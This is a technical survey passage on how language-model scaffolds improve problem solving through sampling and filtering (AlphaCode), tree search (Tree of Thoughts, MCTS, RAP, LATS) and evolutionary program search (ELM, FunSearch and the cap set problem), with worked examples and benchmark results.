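Better models gain more from additional samples. The two models in the table start level, but the larger one gains about 5 points per tenfold increase in samples and the smaller one 4.4. Interpolation between the rows puts the larger model at 30.1% with about 340,000 samples, while the smaller one needs a million. Each of the larger model's samples takes nearly five times as much computation, so in this range it still needs more computation to reach the same score. Across all their models, though, Li and colleagues found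 that larger ones eventually outperform smaller ones even when both use the same amount of computation for sampling.

Better training also reduced the number of samples needed. A model with a billion parameters and only basic training on contest problems solved 10.4% of them with 10,000 samples and 15.2% with 100,000. After several changes to the training and the prompts, a model of the same size solved 12.4% with 1,000 samples. The basic version would have needed about 26,000 to match that.

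The validation scores are too high, because some of the programs counted as correct were not good enough for a contest. Li and colleagues checked by hand one accepted program for each of 50 problems. Only 4% were wrong, but 46% were either wrong or too slow. With the original tests, 62% had been wrong. The researchers reduced that share by altering existing test inputs to make new ones and keeping those on which 30 correct human solutions agreed. In the same check on the 164 problems that OpenAI had written for Codex, they found that 30% of the passing programs they examined were wrong. The contest ranking is more trustworthy, since Codeforces judged those programs with its own tests and time limits.

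### Monkeys typing Hamlet

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *A short comment on AlphaCode* (2022), called the system an astonishing accomplishment but compared it in part to monkeys typing *Hamlet*. DeepMind had trained the model remarkably well, he wrote, but it still had to generate a large number of programs.

Davis argued that AlphaCode depends completely on the examples in the problem statement, and that most human entrants could manage without them but AlphaCode's success rate would drop by a factor of about 100. The results for Codex suggest that the drop would vary with difficulty. Filtering multiplied Codex's chance of success with one submission by about 5 on introductory problems, 19 on interview problems and 150 on competition problems, though the success rate on competition problems was only 0.02% before filtering. AlphaCode's ten submissions per problem would reduce the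 loss on easier problems. Still, Davis seems right that the method would achieve little on hard problems without the examples, which the contest organizers wrote.

AlphaCode had slightly more help than a human entrant. If a problem accepted several answers, the researchers replaced the example output with the one most human solutions produced. This affected about five of the problems that AlphaCode solved. Davis also noticed that every problem they had looked at used the same input layout, with the number of test cases on the first line, and warned that a system trained only on this layout might fail on any other.

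The other objection is that Davis expected the number of samples needed to grow exponentially with the length of the program, though he noted that only an experiment could confirm this. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve about a third of problems whose solutions run to around 20 lines. A 200-line program, a standard assignment for second-year students, might then need 10^60 samples. This estimate treats the program as ten 20-line programs that must all be correct in the same sample, so the million is raised to the tenth power.

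Chen and colleagues had already found that Codex's pass rate fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a task. They had asked the model for functions that chain simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case or removing every third character. At that rate, ten more operations would multiply the number of samples needed by roughly 1,000 to 59,000, whereas a human programmer who can chain two such operations can also chain twelve.

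The number of samples needed grows exponentially with program length, but how fast it grows depends on the quality of the generator. Suppose each line is correct with probability q, independently of the others. A correct program of L lines then takes about 1/q^L samples on average, so with q at 0.5, a 20-line program takes about a million.

| Chance that a line is right | Samples for 20 lines | Samples for 200 lines |
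|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 million | 10^60 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1.4 billion |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | 7.5 |

Real lines of code are neither independent nor equally hard, so these are not predictions. But they show how a modest improvement on each line can remove the need for nearly all of the sampling. The steeper slopes of AlphaCode's larger models were some evidence of this, and its successor gave much stronger evidence.

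### AlphaCode 2

Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system with the same basic design as AlphaCode but better components. It generated programs with a family of models based on Gemini Pro, one of the company's general language models, further trained on about 15,000 contest problems and 30 million human programs. The scaffold again drew up to a million samples per problem, but only in C++ and each at a random temperature. About 5% passed the example tests, compared with less than 1% for the original. The scaffold clustered the remaining programs and kept the ten largest clusters. Another version of Gemini Pro, trained to estimate whether a program is correct, then picked the best program from each.

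AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 recent contests, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. Google DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode 2 did better than 85% of entrants, and AlphaCode better than 46%. The solve rate still rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, but AlphaCode 2 solved more problems than AlphaCode with the same number of samples. With about 100 samples per problem, it matched AlphaCode's results with a million.

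A 10,000-fold reduction in samples corresponds to about 13.3 bits. The earlier system had to get those bits by sampling and discarding programs, while the later one got them mostly from better models. The generator's own contribution can't be isolated because Google DeepMind changed the training data and added the scoring model at the same time, and did not report their effects separately.

This largely answers Davis's point about the number of samples, since that number turned out to depend heavily on the generator. It doesn't settle how the number grows with program length, because nobody varied the length. Google DeepMind largely conceded Davis's point about the need for supplied tests. AlphaCode 2 relied heavily on filtering out bad programs, and it was too costly to run at scale. The system scored above the 90th percentile when people specified additional properties to filter by, so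 they deserve part of the credit for that higher score.

Davis also pointed out that people wrote the filtering and selection code by hand. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) still describes a scaffold that clusters programs by behaviour. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), however, OpenAI's o3 model beat an earlier system without using hand-built clustering.

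The estimate of 10^60 samples also assumes that nothing checks a program until it is finished. If each 20-line part could be tested separately, ten parts would take about ten million samples in total, because the sample counts for the parts would be added instead of multiplied. Contest problems come with tests for whole programs only, so a scaffold needs some other way to judge unfinished programs to achieve this reduction.

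## 2023: tree search over partial answers

In 2023, researchers began using the language model itself to judge unfinished answers. In the best-known example, *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 both propose steps and score the results.

### Four choices

To use the method on a new problem, a programmer first decides what counts as a step, which the paper calls a "thought". A step should be small enough for the model to suggest several different ones, but large enough to judge, since a single token rarely shows whether an answer is going well. Yao and colleagues made each step one line of calculation in an arithmetic puzzle, one word in a crossword, and a whole plan in a writing task.

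The programmer also chooses how the model proposes steps. Separate calls with the same prompt work for plans, because two sampled plans are rarely alike. With four small numbers, separate calls would mostly repeat each other, so it is better to ask for a list of different steps in one call. To score partial answers, the model can either grade each one on its own or look at several together and vote for the best. Voting suits prose because passages are easier to compare than to grade.

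The last choice is the order of the search. *Breadth-first search* adds one step to each partial answer it has kept, scores the results, keeps the best few and repeats. *Depth-first search* follows the most promising branch until it finds an answer or the evaluator rates the branch as hopeless, then returns to the last point with an untried option. Yao and colleagues used breadth-first search for the arithmetic puzzle, which always takes three steps, and depth-first search for crosswords, which take more.

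### Making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13

The arithmetic puzzle is the Game of 24, in which the player must use each of the four numbers exactly once. Every step replaces two numbers with one result.

*Fleet of Agents* (2024) reprints the prompts. The proposal prompt shows the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14 with a list of possible next steps, such as 8 / 2 = 4, and the numbers that each step leaves. The evaluation prompt asks whether the remaining numbers can reach 24. In its examples, the model tries a few sums and then gives a verdict of "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" (the prompt's own word for the middle grade is "likely"). A first round on 4, 9, 10 and 13 might look like this:

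| Proposed step | Numbers left | Possible verdict | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Sure | Yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Maybe | Yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | Maybe | No |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Impossible | No |

The scaffold drops the last row and extends the others. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might propose 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10, a dead end, or 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. The evaluator marks the second proposal "sure", and the final step is 4 × 6 = 24. In one more call, the model writes the whole path as a single expression, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24.

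A scaffold that keeps only one state depends on the evaluator getting every verdict right. A scaffold that keeps five can still find the solution that starts from 6, 9 and 13, even if the evaluator rates those numbers only "maybe". The prompts also helped, because one of their worked examples, 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)) = 24, solves this same puzzle. The puzzle therefore illustrates the method but would be a poor test of it.

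### The test on 100 games

Yao and colleagues compared tree search with *chain-of-thought prompting* on 100 fairly hard games. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its intermediate steps and then the answer in one pass.

| Method, all with GPT-4 | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9% |
| Any of 100 chains correct | 49% |
| Tree keeping one state | 45% |
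| Tree keeping five states | 74% |

In about 60% of the chains, the first step left three numbers that could no longer make 24, so the remaining steps were wasted.

The majority vote is a weak baseline, since simple arithmetic is enough to check a proposed answer to this game. A fairer comparison is with the 49% of games for which at least one chain was correct. The tree that kept one state came close to that figure even though it could not undo a bad choice, so much of the gain seems to come from checking each step before taking the next. Keeping alternatives added another 29 points. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) lists 6,700 generated tokens for the 100 chains and fewer for the tree, so more output does not explain the tree's better results. But the model also has to read a prompt full of examples on each of the tree's many calls, so the tree is not necessarily cheaper.

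Later work changed one part at a time. A 2023 replication of Tree of Thoughts that used the weaker GPT-3.5 as both generator and evaluator solved only 20% of games. Cumulative Reasoning, a different scaffold, solved 94% with GPT-4. *Reason from Future* (2025) reports that Cumulative Reasoning visited an average of 13.7 states per game, against 61.2 for Tree of Thoughts. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81% with a leaner search. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) reduces evaluation calls by using the probabilities the generator has already assigned to its steps to help choose which branch to extend.

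Newer models need tree search less. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) tested reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Without tree search, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% of its Games of 24, OpenAI's o3 54% and DeepSeek R1 47%. On the harder half, the scores fell to 65%, 22% and 32%. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) found that an earlier model, o1, often answered wrongly that a game had no solution. Those models are now well behind the best. In *The Token Games* (2026), where models set puzzles for one another, GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of the puzzles it faced and GPT-4o, from 2024, solved 20.8%. These puzzles differ from the Game of 24, but a model that strong is unlikely to need tree search to solve it.

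A small model can also solve the games without writing out its reasoning. *Beyond Autoregression* trained a diffusion model, which refines all of an answer's tokens together instead of writing them from left to right. It solved 76% of games with answers of 26 tokens.

### Monte Carlo tree search step by step

Breadth-first search never goes back to a state it has dropped, so wrongly judging one state "impossible" can lose the only solution. MCTS keeps every branch and uses later results to decide which ones to explore further. It repeats four phases until its search budget runs out.

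In *selection*, the scaffold starts at the root and moves down the tree, at each level choosing the child with the highest value of

Q + c × sqrt( ln N(parent) / N(node) )

Here Q is the node's average past score, N counts visits, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours branches that have done well. The second favours branches that the search has visited less often, since it shrinks with each visit to a node and grows slowly with visits to its siblings. A node with no visits has an infinite score, so the search tries every child at least once. This rule, called UCT, dates from 2006.

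Suppose a node has had ten visits, divided among three children.

| Child | Visits | Average score | Value with c = 1 | Value with c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 0.68 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 1.72 | 0.50 |

With c = 1, the search revisits C because one bad result is little evidence, but with c = 0.2 it returns to A.

When selection reaches a node without children, *expansion* uses the generator to produce possible next steps and adds them as children. *Simulation* then continues from one of them to a finished answer, usually with a quick rule for choosing steps, and scores the result. In *back-up*, the scaffold passes the score to every node on the path to the root, adding one to each visit count and updating each average. If the visit to C ends with a score of 0, C's average falls from 0.2 to 0.1 over two visits. With c = 1, C's value drops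 to about 1.20, so the next iteration goes to B, at 1.39.

Tree search can also back up values other than the average. Wei and colleagues found that systems for writing code often back up the maximum, because one working program is enough. Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents sometimes back up the minimum, because an argument is only as good as its weakest piece of evidence.

### One model in every role

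MCTS needs a way to propose actions, predict what each action leads to and score the outcome. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) used the same language model for all three. They called the method Reasoning via Planning (RAP) and mostly ran it on Meta's LLaMA-33B.

They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021. A state is the set of quantities worked out so far, and an action is a sub-question, such as how many eggs remain after breakfast. The model proposes several sub-questions using one prompt. It then answers a sub-question several times using another prompt, which produces the next state, and the share of samples that give the most common answer is its confidence score. The model also judges whether the sub-question is useful, using a third prompt, and the probability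 of the token "Yes" is a second score. The reward for the step is a weighted geometric mean of the two scores, r₁^α × r₂^(1−α).

One chain of thought solved 29.4% of the problems, and a single iteration of RAP solved 40.0%. In the first iteration there are no earlier results to guide the search, so this gain must come from splitting the problem into sub-questions and choosing among them. Ten iterations solved 48.6%, or 51.6% with a vote across all the paths found. But ten independent chains with a majority vote already solved 46.8% with many fewer calls than ten iterations of RAP, so the tree itself added little on these problems.

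The gains were much larger in Blocksworld, where a plan must rearrange up to five blocks into given stacks.

| Method | 2-step problems | 4-step | 6-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one chain | 17% | 2% | 0% |
| LLaMA-33B, any of 10 chains | 23% | 7% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one chain | 50% | 63% | 40% |
| RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% |

A six-step problem can have up to 5^6, or 15,625, action sequences, and RAP found a working plan for 42% of these problems in 20 iterations. A much weaker model with the tree did better than GPT-4 without one. Unlike the chains, however, RAP also used ordinary code to list the legal moves, so the model could not choose an illegal one, and part of its reward counted how many of the goal's conditions the predicted state met. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the tree from the effects of the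 move list and the goal count.

RAP also raised the share of fully correct proofs on PrOntoQA, a test of formal logic, from 64.8% to 78.8%. With the larger Llama-2 70B on the full set of Blocksworld problems, it raised the success rate in the harder of two settings from 5% to 51%, though the rate was only 9% for 12-step plans.

### Real feedback in place of predictions

In RAP, a wrong prediction about where a block ends up carries over into every later step on that branch. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for such predictions. Its system, LATS, carries out each proposed action in an environment, such as a search tool, a website or a program interpreter, and stores the result in the node. The model then scores the node using that result. The scaffold combines this score with one for how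 often the model proposed the same action, since actions that recur across samples tend to be better. If an attempt fails, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to later prompts.

MCTS has to return to earlier states. This is easy when the state is text, because the scaffold can paste in the earlier conversation, but harder when actions have consequences. One test of LATS used WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million products, where it made up to 30 attempts per instruction. An attempt can end in a purchase, so the same search in a real store could place many orders before finding the right item. In terms of Karnofsky's distinction between calculating and acting, LATS can calculate its answer only by acting, and it is safe to the extent that the environment can undo its actions.

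With GPT-3.5, LATS satisfied all the conditions of a WebShop instruction 38% of the time. ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting along a single path, reached 28%, or 32% with the best of 30 attempts. Human experts reached 59.6%. There were only 50 instructions, so LATS's lead over the best of 30 ReAct attempts is about three purchases.

The gap was wider on HotPotQA, whose questions each require information from at least two Wikipedia articles. Zhou and colleagues tested 100 of these questions. LATS answered 63% correctly using 50 attempts with five options at each step, or about 250 samples, while ReAct solved 42% with the best of 250 attempts. This is good evidence for the search because the sample counts are similar. The absolute figures mean less, because every method received feedback from the environment on whether its answer was right, which a user with a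 real question would not have. Even with this feedback, LATS's success rate fell from 63% to 37% when the researchers removed the model's own scores for unfinished attempts. It fell to 42% when they replaced MCTS with depth-first search, and to 58% without the notes on failures.

The programming experiments used the 164 problems that OpenAI had written to evaluate Codex. Each node in the tree was a complete program, as in the tree searches that later work compared with evolutionary loops. The model wrote four tests for each problem, and the scaffold scored each program by the share it passed. After up to eight rounds of five programs each, the scaffold submitted the highest-scoring program to the real tests.

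| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 46.9% | 80.1% |
| Reflexion: repeated attempts with notes on failures, no tree | 68.1% | 91.0% |
| LATS | 83.8% | 92.7% |

Tree search scored nearly 16 points higher than Reflexion with the weaker model and less than 2 points higher with the stronger one, which had little room left to improve.

### How accurate the evaluator has to be

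In all of these systems, an evaluator decides which unfinished answers deserve more work. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) measured how good that evaluator has to be. It compared a version of MCTS with *re-ranking*, another name for best-of-N. In every test, CodeLlama-13B generated the answers, which were database queries for two benchmarks, Spider and Bird, and short Python programs for GSM8K.

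To control the evaluator's accuracy, the researchers built an artificial one that had access to the correct answers. With probability τ it returned the true score s, and otherwise 1 − s. At τ = 0.8 or below, tree search consistently did worse than re-ranking. At 0.9, its results rose sharply and it began to outperform re-ranking. With a perfect evaluator, tree search solved 76.2% of the Spider problems, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking.

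Tree search needs a better evaluator than re-ranking, which compares finished programs once, because it relies on more judgments. If a program takes five steps and the evaluator picks the right branch with probability 0.8 each time, all five choices are right in only 33% of runs. At 0.9, they are all right in 59%. A real search can recover from some mistakes, but Chen, White and colleagues found that once a wrong partial program got a high score, their search hardly explored anything else.

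The language models tested as evaluators mostly fell short. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the correct one about 76% of the time on database queries, and CodeLlama-13B was close to chance on Bird. Running each query and showing the evaluator the result helped far more than changing the search, raising GPT-3.5's accuracy on Spider from 67% to 90%. Even then, tree search solved 66% of the problems and re-ranking solved 67%. On Bird, tree search took between 260 and 405 seconds per problem, while re-ranking took about 20.

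The 90% threshold comes from one small generator and one version of MCTS, so it isn't a general rule. GPT-4-Turbo already scored 93.8% on GSM8K, but it was too expensive to use in the full experiments. Evaluators have improved since, but so have generators, which leaves fewer mistakes for tree search to fix. Wei and colleagues' 2026 survey similarly concludes that tree search is worthwhile when a program can reliably check final answers, as in mathematics and coding, where it often adds 10 to 40% over taking the model's most likely answer.

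### A puzzle too small to need a model

In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) objected that these systems spend huge numbers of model calls on problems that ordinary search solves immediately. The Game of 24 has at most 4,573 states, including the start. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can give at most six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are at most 36 states after one step, 36 × 18 = 648 after two and 648 × 6 = 3,888 after three.

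A search is *sound* if every solution it returns is correct, and *complete* if it finds a solution whenever one exists. Tree of Thoughts is neither, despite all its model calls. The model can make an arithmetic mistake or use a number twice, so a path that seems to reach 24 may be wrong. The model can also fail to propose a useful step or judge a good state impossible, which removes the solution from the tree.

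Katz and colleagues instead asked the model to write code for the parts of the search, mainly a function that lists the legal next states and a test for the goal. Plain breadth-first search with this code solved all 1,362 solvable games. Across four benchmark problems, the approach reached 100% accuracy with a few model calls, while the methods they compared it with needed hundreds of thousands and solved fewer problems. A person had to check the code and ask for corrections. Cao, Katz and colleagues later automated this step in *Automating Thought of Search* and still solved every problem in the domains they tested.

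This is a strong objection to using the Game of 24 as evidence for tree search with language models. It is weaker for shopping or questions about Wikipedia, because nobody can write a short function that lists every useful next step. Exhaustive search also has limits. By the same count, a game with six numbers has about 24.7 million states, and *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large instance quickly.

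The experiment also makes it harder to say what counts as a non-planning component. The method did not require the model itself to search, but the model wrote a program that searched perfectly. Even if we knew that a model could not search, we could therefore infer little about what its code could do when someone else runs it.

### When a bigger budget makes the answer worse

In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) found that a popular kind of MCTS can do worse when given more time, though it should do at least as well. The design comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. A trained value network scores new nodes directly, without simulation, and selection also takes into account the probability the generator assigns to each step. In the paper, the generator and the value network were both based on Llama2-7B, with extra training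 for each task.

| Method | GSM8K, medium budget | GSM8K, large budget | Game of 24, medium budget | Game of 24, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style search | 56.7% | 53.6% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Repaired search | 57.9% | 58.4% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

On GSM8K, the medium budget was 6,000 to 8,000 tokens per problem and the large budget was 16,000 to 18,000. On the Game of 24, the budgets were smaller and the drop was barely larger than the variation between settings, so most of the evidence comes from GSM8K.

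Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the trees behind wrong answers and found that the search had spent most of its visits on a few steps. The scaffold then favours the most visited step, so a step that gets more visits early on keeps being chosen, and a larger budget only widens the gap between its visit count and the others'. Studies in 2024 found a related problem in beam search, where a wider search finds more wrong steps that the evaluator overrates.

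The fix changes how the search divides its simulations among the possible steps at the root, so that no step gets most of them before the others have been adequately tested. The search first samples several different steps according to their probabilities, by adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution to the steps' log-probabilities and keeping those with the highest totals. Sequential Halving then divides the simulations among the sampled steps. With eight steps and 24 simulations, it runs three rounds of eight simulations. Each step gets one simulation in the first round, the best four get two each in the second, and the best two get four each in the third.

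In a separate test on GSM8K, the repaired search scored 60.1%. Removing Sequential Halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7. The repair stops the decline, but extra computation still helps little on these problems. Going from the medium to the large budget more than doubled the tokens and added half a point.

The two tasks also differ in how much they gain from tree search. Best-of-32, with the same value network choosing among finished answers, scored 53.4% on GSM8K with 3,500 tokens, about three points below the AlphaZero-style search at its medium budget. On the Game of 24, it scored 54.1% with 2,500 tokens, 30 points below a tree search that used 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. This is plausibly because a bad first step in the Game of 24 usually ruins the attempt, and a trained evaluator can often detect the mistake from the three remaining numbers.

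## 2022 to 2023: evolution with a language model proposing the changes

An evolutionary loop starts with a complete program, however poor, and changes it, so there are no unfinished answers to judge. The hard part is finding changes that improve the program.

### Why random edits rarely help

Genetic programming, the older method of evolving programs, mostly changes them at random. It might delete an operation, swap one variable for another or replace part of a program with random code. Even a small change to code often breaks the program or makes it do something unrelated, whereas a small change to a neural network's parameters usually has a small effect. Many useful edits, such as renaming a variable everywhere it appears, also require several changes at once.

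*Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to propose the edits instead. The 300-million-parameter model was trained on *diffs*, records of the changes programmers make to files on GitHub, along with the messages describing them. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model wrote an edit that a programmer might have made.

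"Evolution through Large Models" compared a language model with random mutation at repairing a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The function contained up to five bugs (four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor), and each method had to fix them all in a single edit. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 random mutations fixed all five. The language model could fix all five, and its success rate dropped noticeably only with the fifth bug, the wrong divisor, which was a different kind of error from the others.

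The main experiment used Sodarace, a simulation in which flat robots made of masses and oscillating springs try to walk. Each candidate was a Python program that builds a robot, and its score was the distance the robot travelled. The model's training data contained no such programs. Lehman and colleagues combined the model with the MAP-Elites algorithm, which sorts robots by height, width and mass into a 12 × 12 × 12 grid (1,728 cells) and keeps the best robot in each cell. At each step, the scaffold picks a stored robot and prompts the model to edit its program. It stores the new robot if that robot's cell is empty or holds a worse one. Starting from a single hand-written robot, runs of about a million evaluations generally filled most of the grid. Training the model further on edits that had produced stored robots considerably improved the search.

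One of the starting designs led to robots that scored well but seemed to rely on chaotic movements suited only to flat ground. The evaluator couldn't detect this because it tested robots only on flat ground. The researchers left these robots out of the later stages.

MAP-Elites keeps many kinds of robot because a loop that keeps only the best program can stop producing new kinds. This is a particular risk with language models. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models edit a program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid edit, whether or not it was an improvement. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the edits returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Random mutation repeated structures far less often. The programs were written in a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, so the figures may differ for Python. Still,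 a language model seems to make more sensible but less varied edits than random mutation, so the scaffold has to supply the variety.

### Keeping each gain

Suppose a program needs five improvements, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in any one candidate. Getting all five in a single sample takes an average of 100^5, or 10 billion, tries. A loop that keeps each improvement and builds on it needs about 100 tries for each, or 500 in total. If the improvements can come in any order, the loop needs only about 230 tries, because early candidates have several ways to succeed.

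This works only if every intermediate step raises the score. If the first two improvements raise it only when they appear together, finding that pair takes 10,000 tries and the total rises to 10,300. If the score doesn't change until all five are present, the loop again needs 10 billion tries.

The four-bit function shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the evaluator counts correct answers over all 16 possible inputs. A program that adds only three of the bits is right on the 8 inputs where the missing bit is 0. Programs that add two bits, add one bit, or always return 0 also get 8 right. The score stays at 8 until the program includes all four bits, so selection can't favor programs that include more of them, and the generator has to make the remaining changes in one edit.

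The generator also has to be able to propose each step. In *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026) made this condition precise for a loop that evolves scientific simulators and weights them by how well they explain a dataset. They proved that an idealized version of the loop converges to the correct distribution over simulators as the number of candidates grows. The proof assumes, among other things, that the language model has some chance of proposing every simulator that could be right, and that the scores are exact. Their practical system has to estimate the scores, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to it.

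### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied this kind of loop to open problems in mathematics, using a system called FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space". Google DeepMind (2023) announced the results as the first time anyone had used a large language model to make a new discovery on a challenging open problem in science or mathematics.

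A person gives FunSearch an evaluator, a program skeleton and a first version, which can be trivial, of one function in that skeleton. The language model rewrites only that function. Most of the work used Codey, a Google model for writing code, without training it on the results. The researchers chose a fast model over a better but slower one and drew about a million samples for their results.

In each round, the scaffold picks two earlier versions of the function and puts them in the prompt in ascending order of score. For a function called "priority", it names them priority_v0 and priority_v1. The prompt ends with the first line of priority_v2, and the model has to write the rest of the function. A model that continues the pattern will tend to write a function that is similar to the two examples and may score higher. The scaffold draws four completions from each prompt, runs them, throws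 out those that crash or take too long, and stores the rest.

The program database consists of ten *islands*, separate populations that evolve independently. Both examples in a prompt come from the same island, and the new functions go back to it. Every four hours, the scaffold empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. If one island gets stuck, the others continue, and promising islands get more time.

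Within an island, programs with identical scores on every test input form a cluster. The scaffold chooses cluster i with probability

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T), where T = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N) / N)

Here s_i is the cluster's score, n is the number of programs on the island, T₀ is 0.1 and N is 30,000. The formula is the same softmax that turns a language model's raw scores into token probabilities. On a new island, T is about 0.1, so a cluster that scores 0.1 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. At 15,000 programs, T has halved, and the same cluster is 7.4 times as likely. As the island approaches 30,000 programs, the scaffold chooses the top cluster almost every time. At 30,000, T jumps back to 0.1.

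If the score is the size of a set, the scores of any two clusters differ by at least one point. Even at the highest temperature, one extra point makes a cluster at least e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely to be picked. The rule therefore nearly always picks the top cluster, and variety comes mainly from the islands and from different programs with equal scores. Within a cluster, the scaffold is more likely to pick shorter programs.

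Complete separation may not be the best way to use islands. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar system that varied how often prompts combined programs from different islands. The system performed worst when prompts never combined them, as in FunSearch, and best when prompts combined them half the time, the highest rate tested.

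### Building a cap set

The best-known test of FunSearch was the cap set problem. A *cap set* is a set of vectors of length n, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to zero in every position modulo 3. Geometrically, no three lie on a line, where lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. With n = 2, the vectors (0,0), (0,1) and (0,2) form a line because their sum is (0,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3. The largest cap sets in two dimensions have four members, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

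Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. In eight there are 6,561 vectors, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possible answers at around 3^1,600. FunSearch searches instead for a function that gives each vector a priority. The human-written skeleton turns the function into a cap set:

```
cap_set = empty
for each vector, from highest priority to lowest:
    if it forms no line with two members of cap_set:
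        add it to cap_set
score = size of cap_set
```

The first version of the function gives every vector priority 0, and the skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order. The skeleton therefore accepts every vector made only of 0s and 1s and rejects every vector that contains a 2, because any such vector forms a line with two already accepted. This gives 2^n vectors, or 256 in eight dimensions. The table compares this starting point with the record sizes that Romera-Paredes (2024) listed in a keynote talk.

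| Dimensions | All vectors | Starting function | Previous record | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 81 | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 729 | 64 | 112 | 112 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 128 | 236 | 236 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 256 | 496 | 512 |

The previous record in eight dimensions came from a complicated combination of smaller cap sets. FunSearch found its 512-point set without instructions for combining smaller ones.

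The result was a short program, so people could study how it worked. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the researchers first noticed that the greedy procedure had chosen 128 vectors with no zeros before any others. They then saw in the code that a vector's priority depended on whether certain pairs of entries, such as the second and the last, matched. The 128 vectors are exactly the zero-free vectors in which at least two of three such pairs match. After more analysis like this, they wrote an explicit description of the whole set, which resembles a known construction in six dimensions.

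Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of 512. At that rate, one success takes 35 runs on average, and a 95% chance of at least one takes about 100. The researchers estimated that a two-million-sample run on a related problem would cost $800 to $1,400 with an open model. If cap set runs cost about the same, one success would cost roughly $28,000 to $49,000. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, cite the 4 in 140 as part of a "reproducibility crisis" and want developers to report the spread of results as well as the best one. That is a fair request, especially for comparing methods. The low success rate doesn't cast doubt on the set itself, since a computer can check that its 512 vectors contain no line. Choosing the best of 140 runs is also a form of sample and filter, in which each sample is a whole evolutionary run.

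### A symmetry in the code

Mathematicians are more interested in how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. If c_n is the maximum size in n dimensions, the *capacity* C is the limit of c_n^(1/n) as n increases. Any single cap set gives a lower bound on C. The new set gives 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is less than the 2.195 from the old six-dimensional set of 112. So the 512-element set was a record for its dimension but did not improve the lower bound on the capacity, which was already 2.2180. The upper bound was 2.756.

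To raise the lower bound, Romera-Paredes and colleagues searched for *admissible sets*, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into very large ones. An admissible set consists of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2. Each vector has the same number w of non-zero entries, and no two vectors have them in exactly the same positions. Any three vectors must also have a position where their entries are, in some order, 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2. With 12 dimensions and w = 7, such a set can have at most 792 members, the number of ways to choose 7 positions out of 12. Three of five FunSearch runs reached 792, which raised the bound to 2.2184. A standard constraint solver had failed on this case, even with 1,024 copies running for at least 50 hours each and extra constraints that a mathematician had designed.

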